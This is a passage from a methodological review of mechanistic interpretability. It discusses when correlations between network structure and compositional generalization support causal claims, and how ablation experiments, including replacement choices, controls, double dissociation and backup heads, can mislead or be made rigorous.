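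The study compared a standard transformer with three variants, including one designed to be modular, on SCAN and COGS. The index correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy (r = 0.94, p < 10⁻⁶). It also rose earlier in training for architectures with a stronger built-in tendency towards modularity. The index requires no labelled out-of-distribution examples, so researchers could use it to predict poor generalization before anyone has built a test.

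Because CMI is measured by patching, each value is a causal finding about how one network's representations respond to a change. The link between CMI and accuracy is only observational, because each network's CMI resulted from its architecture and training and was not set experimentally. In the notation of the refusal example, the study observes P(accuracy | CMI = c), whereas a causal claim about differences between models concerns P(accuracy | do(CMI = c)). Similarly, a doctor who measures fitness with a treadmill test intervenes on every patient, but a finding that fitter patients live longer is still observational. The four architectures may differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

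The reported figures also reveal something about the sample. For n independent points, the significance of a correlation follows from

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of r = 0.94 has a two-sided p of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ with 14 points and about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ with 13, so the analysis must have used at least 14 points. Four architectures and two benchmarks make only eight pairs, which would give a p of about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The extra points presumably come from repeated runs, checkpoints, model sizes or separate test splits.

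Points from networks that share an architecture are not fully independent. Ten seeds of one architecture provide very little evidence about whether modular architectures in general do better, though they provide plenty about that architecture. If the architecture is the proper unit of analysis, n is 4, and a correlation of 0.94 has a p-value of 0.06. Pooling the benchmarks could add to the problem, because if networks have both a higher index and higher accuracy on the easier benchmark, that alone can produce a correlation. Plotting each architecture and benchmark separately would show how much of the relationship remains.

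Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also prove that if a network's index on the training data is at least M₀, its accuracy gap on unseen combinations exceeds its ordinary generalization gap by at most O(1 − M₀), plus statistical terms. This is stronger than a correlation because it applies however the network came to have a high index, provided that the theorem's assumptions hold. However, the O-notation doesn't specify the constant. With an index of 0.9, a constant of 1 would limit the extra gap to 10 percentage points, but a constant of 10 would allow 100, making the bound useless. The bound also doesn't imply that networks with a low index generalize badly. Nor does it imply that networks with a high index are accurate, since a network that fails equally often on familiar and unfamiliar inputs has no gap.

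### Circuit stability

Liu's score and the CMI look for structure in layers. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, instead asks whether a model uses the same connections for different versions of a task. For each connection e between components, Sun estimates the average change in a performance measure L when that connection is ablated:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(full model)]

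The full list of values is a "soft circuit", which records how important each connection is rather than only whether it is included. Sun then ranks the connections for each of two subtasks and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model is stable if these correlations are high on average.

The main experiment used gemma-2-2b, a language model with two billion parameters and more than 79,000 such connections, on 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in how many digits each number had, from one to eight. When Sun counted two soft circuits as equivalent at a correlation of 0.6, the problems fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, which suggests that the model does not treat addition as commutative. Consistent with this, it got 70% of problems right when adding a two-digit number to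 a six-digit one, but 47% with the order reversed. Sun describes this as "a potential causal link" between unstable circuits and failures to generalize.

The match is loose, though, because accuracy was almost the same for one-digit plus eight-digit problems (71%) as for the reverse (69%), even though these also belong to different families. Within the family where both numbers have the same length, accuracy fell from 94% with two digits to 22% with eight, so a circuit that works for some problems in a family can evidently fail on others.

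More stability is not always better either, so a researcher has to decide from the task which inputs *ought* to share a circuit. Sun gave phi-1.5, another small language model, logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions built only from *not*, *True* and *False*, parentheses don't affect the answer, yet the model used significantly different circuits when Sun added them, and its performance dropped by 40%. In expressions that also contain *and*, parentheses can change the answer, so different circuits are appropriate. The model used different circuits for these too, and its performance held steady.

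Sun also increased stability by prompting two larger models to reason step by step about sports statements, and accuracy rose too. But the prompt could have improved stability and accuracy separately, so this intervention doesn't show that the rise in stability improved accuracy. Sun acknowledges that two different circuits may implement the same algorithm, and that the results could depend on how researchers divide the network into components.

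### Choosing the units

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that whether a network appears modular can depend on whether researchers ablate single neurons or directions in activation space. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one task depends on the sum of their activations and another on the difference. Ablating either neuron damages both tasks, so the layer seems to have no modules. Removing the sum while leaving the difference intact damages only the first task. The layer does have modules, but each is a direction that combines both neurons.

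Saha and colleagues tested for double dissociation, which neuroscientists use to show that two functions rely on separate parts of the brain. Ablating one part must impair task A and spare task B, and ablating another must do the reverse. They measured this in recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They first assigned single neurons to each task, then searched for a rotation of the activations that would separate the tasks, and finally for a more flexible linear transformation.

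For two tasks with no shared computation, the results depended on the networks' activation function, the non-linear function each neuron applies to its input. Networks with tanh scored 0.00 on a double-dissociation index when the units were single neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a linear transformation. Networks with softplus scored 0.59, 0.73 and 0.70 in the same three cases. Because a flexible search might find apparent modules in any network, Saha and colleagues tested each separation on held-out data and ran further controls. They interpret the results as evidence that the structure existed before the search.

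They also separated grammar from meaning in language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, again much more successfully with transformed activations than with single neurons. This evidence is weaker because they did no ablation and checked only whether sentences with similar grammar, or similar meaning, lay close together in the corresponding part of the space. No one has yet tested whether removing the grammatical part would damage a model's grammar but leave its handling of meaning intact.

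The choice of units also affects how much models appear to differ in specialization. The softplus networks score 0.59 higher than the tanh networks when the units are neurons, but only 0.23 higher after a linear transformation. The correlation between specialization and generalization across architectures could therefore be strong with one set of units and weak with another, so researchers who try several sets should report the results for all of them.

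## Deciding what a correlation supports

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found across four architectures that networks with a higher specialization score also do better on unseen combinations, and Liu reported that the two quantities change at similar times during training. Concluding from these results that the structure causes the generalization requires four more premises: nothing else raises both quantities, the ability to generalize does not itself lead to the structure, the structure contributes to performance on unseen combinations, and the two scores measure different things. Each premise rules out another explanation of the correlation, and the correlation alone establishes none of them.

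### Four rival explanations

The most familiar alternative explanation for a correlation is a common cause. Within one run, training progress changes almost everything a researcher can measure about a network, so any two measurements are likely to be correlated. Between runs, the common cause may be a hyperparameter, a setting the researcher chooses before training, such as the number of layers or the weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small).

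Causation can also run in the other direction. Once a network has a working solution, further training may reorganize the components that implement it, as happened to the agreement heads in pythia-1b. Anyone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would see a specialized head and good agreement appear together, and could easily mistake which came first.

A structure may also be a by-product of whatever does produce the behaviour. This is another common cause, but it lies in the solution the network has learned, so comparing networks at the same stage of training does not remove it. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from support vector machines, simple classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary defined by a vector of weights. Such a classifier's error rate has a provable upper limit that falls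 as the vector gets shorter. Yet doubling the vector's length after training leaves the boundary, and so every prediction, unchanged. Data with a wide gap between the classes produce both short vectors and few errors.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a possible case in language models. A probe predicted from the models' activations whether they would answer a problem correctly, but with only 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the part of the activations that carried this information changed 1.5% of the answers. This is weak evidence that the information is a by-product, because only five of the 800 problems were usable for the test and removing certain single heads changed far more answers, up to 63.3% in one model.

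Finally, a score may partly measure the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The Compositional Modularity Index could have this problem. Swapping *jump* for *walk* changes the correct output in a predictable way, so activations near the output of any network that answers correctly will tend to respond consistently to the swap, whatever its earlier layers do. Computing the score on training inputs and measuring accuracy on unseen combinations reduces this overlap, and so does leaving the last layers out of the score.

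### Two worked examples

Let S be the amount of structure, G the quality of generalization and T training progress, with a variance of 1. Suppose that

S = T + e₁

G = T + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with a variance of 0.25 each. S and G each have a variance of 1.25, and their covariance is 1 because T is all they share. The correlation is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. But S does not appear in the equation for G, so setting S to any value leaves G as it was.

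Comparing only networks with the same T would bring the correlation down to zero. In practice researchers have to use a stand-in for T, such as the training loss. If the stand-in is T plus noise with a variance of 0.25, it correlates at 0.8 with both S and G, and the correlation that remains after controlling for it is

(0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.44

A paper could therefore truthfully report that structure still predicts generalization after controlling for loss, even though the structure has no effect at all.

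The second example has the opposite problem. Let U, again with a variance of 1, be the strength of a training setting that encourages the structure but harms generalization by some other route:

S = U + e

G = S − 1.25U

The noise e has a variance of 0.25. Substituting the first equation into the second gives G = e − 0.25U, so the covariance of S and G is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The correlation is zero, yet raising S by 1 with U fixed raises G by 1. The correlation is exactly zero only because of the numbers chosen, but other numbers can also mask the effect. With a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1.25, the correlation would be −0.32, and a helpful structure would look harmful. Attention to syntax in language models may be a real case, since it showed no correlation across seeds, but suppressing it during training had an effect. A missing correlation is therefore not enough to dismiss a mechanism.

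### A head that predicts a rule and works against it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires proper nesting. The test strings, such as *())(*, had equal numbers of each but bad nesting, so a network's answers showed which rule it followed.

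No single-layer network learned nesting. In some of the 180 deeper networks, an attention head distinguished violations, which are positions where more parentheses had closed than opened so far. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for these heads using only strings of the training type. Of the networks with such a head, 96% applied the nesting rule to most test strings, and these networks made up 68% of all those that did so.

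They then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered test accuracy in networks with "violation-detecting" heads, which always favour violations. It raised accuracy in networks with "sign-matching" heads, which favour violations only if the string also ends in one. Both types were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule, so sign-matching heads correlate with the rule even though they partly suppress it. Ablating one head at a time had similar but smaller effects.

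However, the reversal depends on sorting the heads by their attention on the test strings. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues sorted them by their attention on training-type strings, as the prediction did, ablation tended to lower accuracy for both types. The two groupings contain different heads because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to favouring violations on the test strings.

A second population, of 79 language models that turn statements into questions, gives a clearer example of a possible by-product. The models differ essentially only in their seed. Some have a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb, the word that should move to the front. The reported figures imply that 45 of the 59 models with such a head generalized by sentence structure, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. But ablating the heads changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point,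 so either they do nothing for this behaviour or other components can replace them.

### What counts as one observation

A correlation across checkpoints and one across architectures can have the same value and support quite different conclusions.

| Comparison | One independent observation | Claim it can bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | The whole run | Formation |
| Seeds | One trained network | Differences between models of one design |
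| Architectures | One architecture | Differences between models in general |
| Inputs to one network | One input that is not a variant of another | Use, and sometimes function |

Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training, so a hundred checkpoints from one run still count as only one run. In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate one correlation per run and count runs rather than checkpoints. Their 90 language-model runs include five for each of 18 model-task pairs. Runs of the same pair resemble one another, so even 90 overstates how widely the result has been tested.

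Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed holds the design fixed, which removes many common causes of structure and generalization. The comparison is informative only if the networks vary in both, because a correlation cannot appear among networks that all score 99%. The variation is often large. Among the parentheses networks, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training data could shift test accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. Because a single seed may be an outlier, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports how often networks succeed across many seeds.

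Researchers also have to decide what to match across seeds. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), several seeds of Pythia-14M followed similar paths in learning to interpret ambiguous words, but the layer containing the important heads varied. A study that correlated the specialization of layer 3 with accuracy would have compared heads that do different things. It makes more sense to identify heads by their function, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) does with heads that attend to the previous token. Those heads developed on a consistent schedule across the seeds of each model size.

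A correlation may also appear at only some stages of training. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) follows 20 initializations of networks that develop a language of their own. Early in training, the more regular languages generalized better. The relationship disappeared once the languages had become regular enough to generalize well, so comparing only the finished networks would have missed it.

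A correlation across architectures usually rests on very few observations, and two designs rarely differ in just one respect. Inputs are easier to collect, but a thousand prompts made from ten templates are closer to ten observations than to a thousand. Correlations across inputs can also come from a common cause. If short commands are easier, a head that is more active on them will correlate with correct answers whether or not the network uses its output. A correlation across inputs can suggest what a component computes, for instance if its activation follows the carry digit in addition, but the network may never use the result.

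### Why rising curves correlate

Any two straight lines that rise over time have a correlation of 1, whatever they measure. Most training curves rise or fall for much of a run, so two of them will almost always correlate strongly.

Even curves with no trend tend to correlate if they wander. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, studied pairs of independent series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The usual (Pearson) correlation between two such series has a standard deviation of about 0.49, however long they are. Switching to ranks does not solve the problem, because the standard deviation is still 0.47 for Spearman's coefficient and 0.33 for Kendall's.

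Ordinary significance tests add to the problem because they assume independent observations. With 2,000 points, any correlation beyond ±0.044 is significant at the 5% level under Spearman's test, so two unrelated random walks will nearly always appear related. Saving more checkpoints lowers this threshold and increases the rate of false findings. Permutation tests, which shuffle one series to estimate the correlations expected by chance, also fail because shuffling destroys the dependence between neighbouring points.

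Comparing changes instead of levels helps. It tests whether structure and generalization grew unusually fast in the same intervals. For two independent random walks, the changes are the random steps, and their correlation shrinks towards zero as the series get longer. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that the correlation also shrinks towards zero for independent series that keep returning to a stable average.

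Li, Fan and colleagues show how much difference this can make. They tracked the gap between training and validation accuracy, and also measured how much the gradient varies between individual training examples.

| What they correlated | Mean correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.84 | 90 of 90 |
| Levels after removing a linear trend | 0.77 | 89 of 90 |
| Levels after removing a quadratic trend | 0.47 | 82 of 90 |
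| Levels after removing a logarithmic trend | 0.44 | 79 of 90 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.59 | 85 of 90 |

Much of the original correlation of 0.84 comes from the shape of the curves, and how much depends on which trend one removes. The remaining association is substantial and too consistent across runs to dismiss as random drift.

Changes can have a common cause too. A sudden cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps) may make both curves jump in the same interval. Comparing changes within the same interval also misses delayed effects, such as structure that forms at epoch 5 and improves generalization at epoch 8. Subtracting neighbouring values removes most of the signal and combines their measurement errors. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) deals with this noise by smoothing each curve before taking differences. But smoothing makes neighbouring values depend on each other,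 so counting checkpoints overstates the number of independent changes.

### What correlation is good for

A mechanism can predict a behaviour without causing it. If a head reliably indicates which networks will follow the nesting rule, an engineer can use it to flag doubtful networks before anyone has written a test for them, even if the head works against the rule. But the relationship may break when the networks change. Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 proposed predictors of generalization on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments with image classifiers. Some did well on average, but every predictor always got the direction of the effect wrong for at least one kind of change to the set-up.

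Correlation can also narrow down which components to test. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines how GPT-2 completes sentences in which one of two named people receives something. It ranks features, which are directions in the network's activations, by how selectively they respond to a particular name, then removes the top ten one at a time. When the correct answer was the name a feature responded to most, removing that feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 on average. Removing it had almost no effect on other prompts. The search had found features that affect the model's output, but removing 15 of them together still left 98% of the answers correct, so the model did not depend on them.

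When researchers search many components, some will correlate with a behaviour by chance. In a model with 144 heads, about seven will do so at the 5% level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper likewise finds components in a language model with random weights that correlate with whether a film review is positive. A standard correction for multiple tests removes these particular findings. Researchers should apply such a correction and confirm the chosen components on inputs they did not use in the search.

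Timing is the only observational evidence that can refute a causal claim by itself. A cause can't come after its effect, and head L13 H7 appeared after pythia-1b could already handle agreement, so the head can't be what first produced that ability. This argument depends on accurately measuring when the structure appeared, since a weak early version may fall below the detection threshold. Timing can't confirm a causal claim, because many irrelevant structures would also appear just before the behaviour.

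### Strengthening the evidence

More seeds make the estimated correlation more precise. For a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.95 with ten networks and from 0.65 to 0.89 with 40. The structural measurement is also uncertain, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns against relying on a single unstable estimate of a circuit.

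Simple baselines show whether looking inside a network improves predictions of its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues measured how often a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from the attention heads scored 0.85, but predictions from depth, width and weight decay alone scored 0.95. When they held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the score fell to 0.54 for the hyperparameters and 0.73 for the heads. The heads therefore carry information that the hyperparameters do not, which only the held-out test could show. In studies of composition, the obvious baselines are the training loss and accuracy on familiar combinations, and the natural test is to hold out whole architectures.

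Another useful comparison is with networks that should lack the mechanism, such as ones with random weights or partly trained checkpoints. Twenty can be enough, because if the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Fixing predictions beforehand guards against choosing the layer, threshold or score that happens to work. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies the same thresholds and selection rules to each new model and analyses the test data only once. A cue in the prompt changed 63.8% of the answers in a Llama model with three billion parameters and 29.7% in one with a billion, yet the cue was almost equally decodable from both (R² of 0.955 and 0.941). Because the rules were the same for both models, selective analysis is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The result is a counterexample to the idea that decodability tracks influence, but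 two models are too few to show much about the effect of size.

Authors can also state the assumptions under which their evidence would support a causal conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a further 30, but their coders judged those from titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention such a section. For a correlation between structure and generalization, the main assumption is that the two have no remaining common cause. Readers can assess this more easily if authors list the possible common causes they considered.

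None of these measures can separate two hypotheses that predict the same data. In the first worked example, S has no effect on G and the correlation is 0.8. Suppose instead that S does affect G, with G = 0.8S plus independent noise with a variance of 0.45. The variances are still 1.25 and the correlation is still 0.8. If the quantities follow normal distributions, the two hypotheses predict the same joint distribution of S and G. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that can't be distinguished with the available evidence an equivalence class. Training more networks would only measure the 0.8 more precisely, and a prediction fixed beforehand would come true under both hypotheses. Raising S by 1 in an experiment would separate them, because G would stay the same under the first and rise by 0.8 under the second.

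## Removing components and reading the damage

Researchers often start their causal tests with ablation because removing part of a trained network is much easier than adding a chosen amount of structure. The reasoning comes from neuropsychology. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that clinicians mapped the brain's organization by observing how language breaks down after a local injury.

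### Component, replacement, measure and control

In an ablation, the experimenter runs the trained network on a set of inputs, overwriting one component's output on every input and letting the later layers compute as usual. The experimenter then compares the results with those of the intact network. The component can be anything from a neuron to a whole layer. Even when a whole layer is removed, later layers still receive the output of earlier ones through the residual stream.

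A transformer has no "off" value, so the experimenter must put something in the component's place.

| Replacement | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means "no information" | The component may never output zero, and later layers may respond erratically |
| Mean over reference inputs | An average is neutral | The average of several normal states may not be a normal state |
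| Value from another input (resampling) | A real value is safer than an artificial one | It brings in information about the wrong input |

The reference inputs determine what an ablation removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the reference inputs. If every reference command contains *twice*, the mean activation still carries the instruction to repeat, and the ablation will not detect a head that passes that instruction on.

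Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may carry information about a different input or be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one of two named people receives something. For the median component, using the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing with zero, 33% as much as replacing with the mean and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured by these usual methods therefore came from the replacement values.

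Abnormal states are hard to avoid even when the replacement values come from real activations. Grant, Han and colleagues give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. If the activations occupied only the rim, their mean would be the centre, which never occurs normally. These abnormal states are harmless when the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can activate pathways that are normally inactive.

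Published advice favours replacements that stay close to normal activity. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends replacing activations with values from a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. That difference also controls what the ablation removes. The choice of replacement matters most when the experimenter replaces a large part of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when used to remove a circuit. When everything except the circuit was replaced, 33% of predictions were preserved with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampling. It is sensible to report results for at least two replacements and to distrust an effect that appears with only one.

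Agreement between replacements does not rule out spoofing, though. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tested models that combine a broadcast signal with information in a receiver's memory. The memory alone should have allowed about 238 to 271 correct answers out of 512. With the broadcast ablated, the models got only 108 to 140 right, whichever replacement was used, so the ablation had done more than remove information.

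The way damage is measured can also change the conclusion. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed layers one at a time from two models with eight billion parameters. When multiple-choice questions were scored by the probability of each option, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle and late layers also did substantial harm. Small faults have a larger effect on long answers. If an ablation spoils 1% of tokens and any spoiled token makes the answer wrong, 99% of one-token answers are still correct, but only 37% of 100-token answers are.

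Finally, a control estimates how much damage any similar disturbance would do. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a strict control for image classifiers. It calculates the change that mean ablation would make to the residual stream, then applies the same change at the same place with its entries shuffled. Only damage beyond what the shuffled change causes is evidence that the content of a component's output matters. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly as much. In DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones.

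### Why overall damage proves little

Some components are important for almost everything a network does. Song and colleagues found that removing one of the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by up to 80 points at looking up stored pairs and by up to 30 points at choosing a plausible continuation. A researcher who had tested only one of these tasks might have concluded that a layer was specialised for retrieval or for common sense.

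Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this problem directly with six tasks and five language models. They found a circuit for each task and compared its removal with that of an equally large random set of the same kinds of component:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Most circuits passed this test. But removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs hurt the task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did. The difference averaged 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on the method used to find the circuits. The circuits had many MLPs in common, and a random control seldom includes those MLPs. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, though few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

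A useful ablation study therefore needs a second task, one that shares as much as possible with the first except the subroutine in question.

### An ablation for Liu's claim

Liu's suggestion that compositional reasoning may require specialized layers invites a simple experiment. Remove each of the six layers in turn and measure accuracy on training strings and on new combinations of known rules. Here are invented results for two layers:

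| Network | Training strings | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 90% |
| Without layer A | 21% | 15% |
| Without layer B | 95% | 34% |

Removing layer A causes general damage, with losses of 77 and 75 points. Removing layer B causes selective damage, with losses of 3 and 56. Let Δ be the loss of accuracy from removing a layer, and Δ′ the loss from a shuffled change of the same size. The quantity to compare across layers is

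selectivity = (Δ_new − Δ_training) − (Δ′_new − Δ′_training)

If Liu's scores identify the layers that do the composing, selectivity should peak in layer 5 of the masked model. In the causal model, it should peak in layer 1 for new combinations, where that layer has the highest score, and in layer 0 for the transfer strings. The masked model offers the cleaner test because no layer comes after layer 5 to break down or compensate when it is removed. Removing layer 0 is likely to harm everything, since every later layer depends on it.

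Liu's score measures attention, but removing a whole layer also removes its MLP. A second version of the experiment should therefore keep the MLP and make every head in the layer attend equally to all unmasked positions. Uniform attention brings the specialization score close to zero, so this version tests specialization more directly. Both versions need models trained from several seeds, because the same role may be in different layers in different models.

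Even the pattern for layer B could come from general damage. Suppose the right answer scores 5 points above its closest rival on training strings but only 1 point above it on new combinations. An ablation that lowers both margins by 2 points would leave the model right on the training strings and make it wrong on the new combinations. Reporting the margins as well as the accuracies would show whether this had happened.

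Training strings are also an imperfect comparison, because the network may solve them with the same rules it uses for new strings. Removing a layer that composes would then lower accuracy on both, and the damage would look general. One remedy is to include training strings whose last token breaks the rules, which the network can get right only by memorizing them.

### Double dissociation

A single selective loss may only mean that one task is more fragile. A double dissociation, the pattern that Saha and colleagues looked for in recurrent networks, rules out this explanation. With invented losses in percentage points, it might look like this:

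| Removed | Loss on memorized exceptions | Loss on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Layer B | 4 | 52 |
| Layer C | 47 | 6 |

If new combinations were more fragile in general, removing layer C should have harmed them at least as much as it harmed the exceptions. The two tasks must depend on the layers to different degrees, though they may still share most of the network.

The memory half of such a table seems achievable in language models. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), removing 0.02% of Pythia-1B's parameters almost eliminated its ability to recite memorized sequences. The study also tracked prediction error on a control sample, which is necessary for testing selectivity.

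*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* attempts the full design. It uses 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts to find layers, heads and neurons that respond differently to the two kinds, then zeroes or replaces some of them.

| Intervention | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components disabled | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components disabled | −3% | −14% |
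| Random components disabled | −2% | −2% |

This has the form of a double dissociation, and the random control is a strength, but the sample is too small to rely on. With 30 prompts, a 15% loss is four or five answers. Even if five answers changed from right to wrong and none changed back, an exact two-sided test would give p = 0.06. The 2% changes are less than one prompt, so they must be averages or relative to a baseline the table does not give.

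Another problem is that the reasoning prompts don't isolate reasoning. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model can answer by copying the only continent in the prompt. Others are translation puzzles in languages such as Chickasaw. These differ from a question about a capital city in many ways besides requiring reasoning, so the "reasoning" components might instead handle long prompts or unfamiliar words.

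The paper is also inconsistent about where the two abilities lie. It associates early layers with recall and late ones with reasoning, but its cross-validated list of reasoning layers is 1, 2 and 18, while the recall layers include 17, 19 and 25. Although the abstract reports a consistent pattern across Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models, the experimental section describes only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion leaves LLaMA and Mistral for future work. The study therefore offers weak evidence of separable components in one model.

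### Two heads that can each do the job

Ablation can also miss components that matter. Suppose heads P and Q can each add 3 points to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer scores 2. In one network, both heads always contribute. In another, Q contributes only when P does not. The table gives the right answer's lead over the best wrong one.

| Heads present | Both always contribute | Q is a backup |
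|---|---|---|
| P and Q | +4 | +1 |
| P only | +1 | +1 |
| Q only | +1 | +1 |
| Neither | −2 | −2 |

In both networks, either head alone is enough for the task, so removing one does not reduce accuracy, but removing both makes the network fail. An experimenter who removed one head at a time and measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that neither head is involved in the task.

A continuous measure helps in the first network, where removing either head reduces the lead from 4 to 1, but not in the second, where the lead stays at 1. When intact, the first network uses both heads, whereas the second uses only P and has Q as a backup.

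Testing every pair would reveal the redundancy, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs, as well as 487,344 sets of three.

### Self-repair in language models

Researchers first noticed backup heads in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) then reported similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model tested on 1,209 factual prompts. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer also lowered it less. These two effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

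This model was trained without dropout, which had been proposed as an explanation because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks with spare components. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would have a similar effect.

Later work found more mundane causes for some of the repair. In the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences with a name, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to two heads that normally lower the name's score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads across ordinary text and found that repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Some of the repair came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its final scores. Ablating a head tends to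 shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains.

For example, suppose a head contributes 0.5 of the correct answer's score of 15, and removing it makes the rescaling 2% stronger. The score falls by only 0.21, to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, even though no other component has compensated for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization can offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they regard the figure as rough. They suggest either holding the rescaling fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most.

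Real backups do exist, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to find them. In the GPT-2 small circuit, removing the three main name-copying heads reduced the right name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup head from an irrelevant one. Their method therefore measures each candidate's effect before and after removing the main heads, and ranks candidates by the increase. In the example above, removing Q does not affect performance while P is present, but lowers it by 3 points once P is gone. Removing an irrelevant head has no effect in either case.

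The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below chance, so the result depends on which circuit they removed. When they held the recovered heads at their original outputs after removing the main ones, the right name's lead fell sharply, which confirms that the recovered heads were compensating for the main ones.

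### What a null result and a positive result support

If removing a component changes nothing, the network can produce the behaviour without it, on the inputs tested and with the replacement used. The intact network may still use the component. To support the claim that it doesn't, the experimenter needs a measure that is not already near its minimum and an uncertainty interval that excludes any effect large enough to matter. Kousar and Zia, for instance, fixed a margin of 0.10 percentage points before their main runs and required the whole 90% interval to lie inside it. The experimenter also needs to remove the component together with its likely backups, or hold later components at their original outputs. Results for individual inputs are worth checking too, since a head that helps on half of the new combinations and hurts on the other half can have an average effect of zero.

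If removing a component does cause damage, this supports a claim about use only when the damage exceeds that of matched controls on inputs not used to choose the component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds that researchers should check that their code removes what they intend. Five heads in GPT-2 small passed the paper's tests on a copying task, but the evidence that they were specific to copying was not robust.

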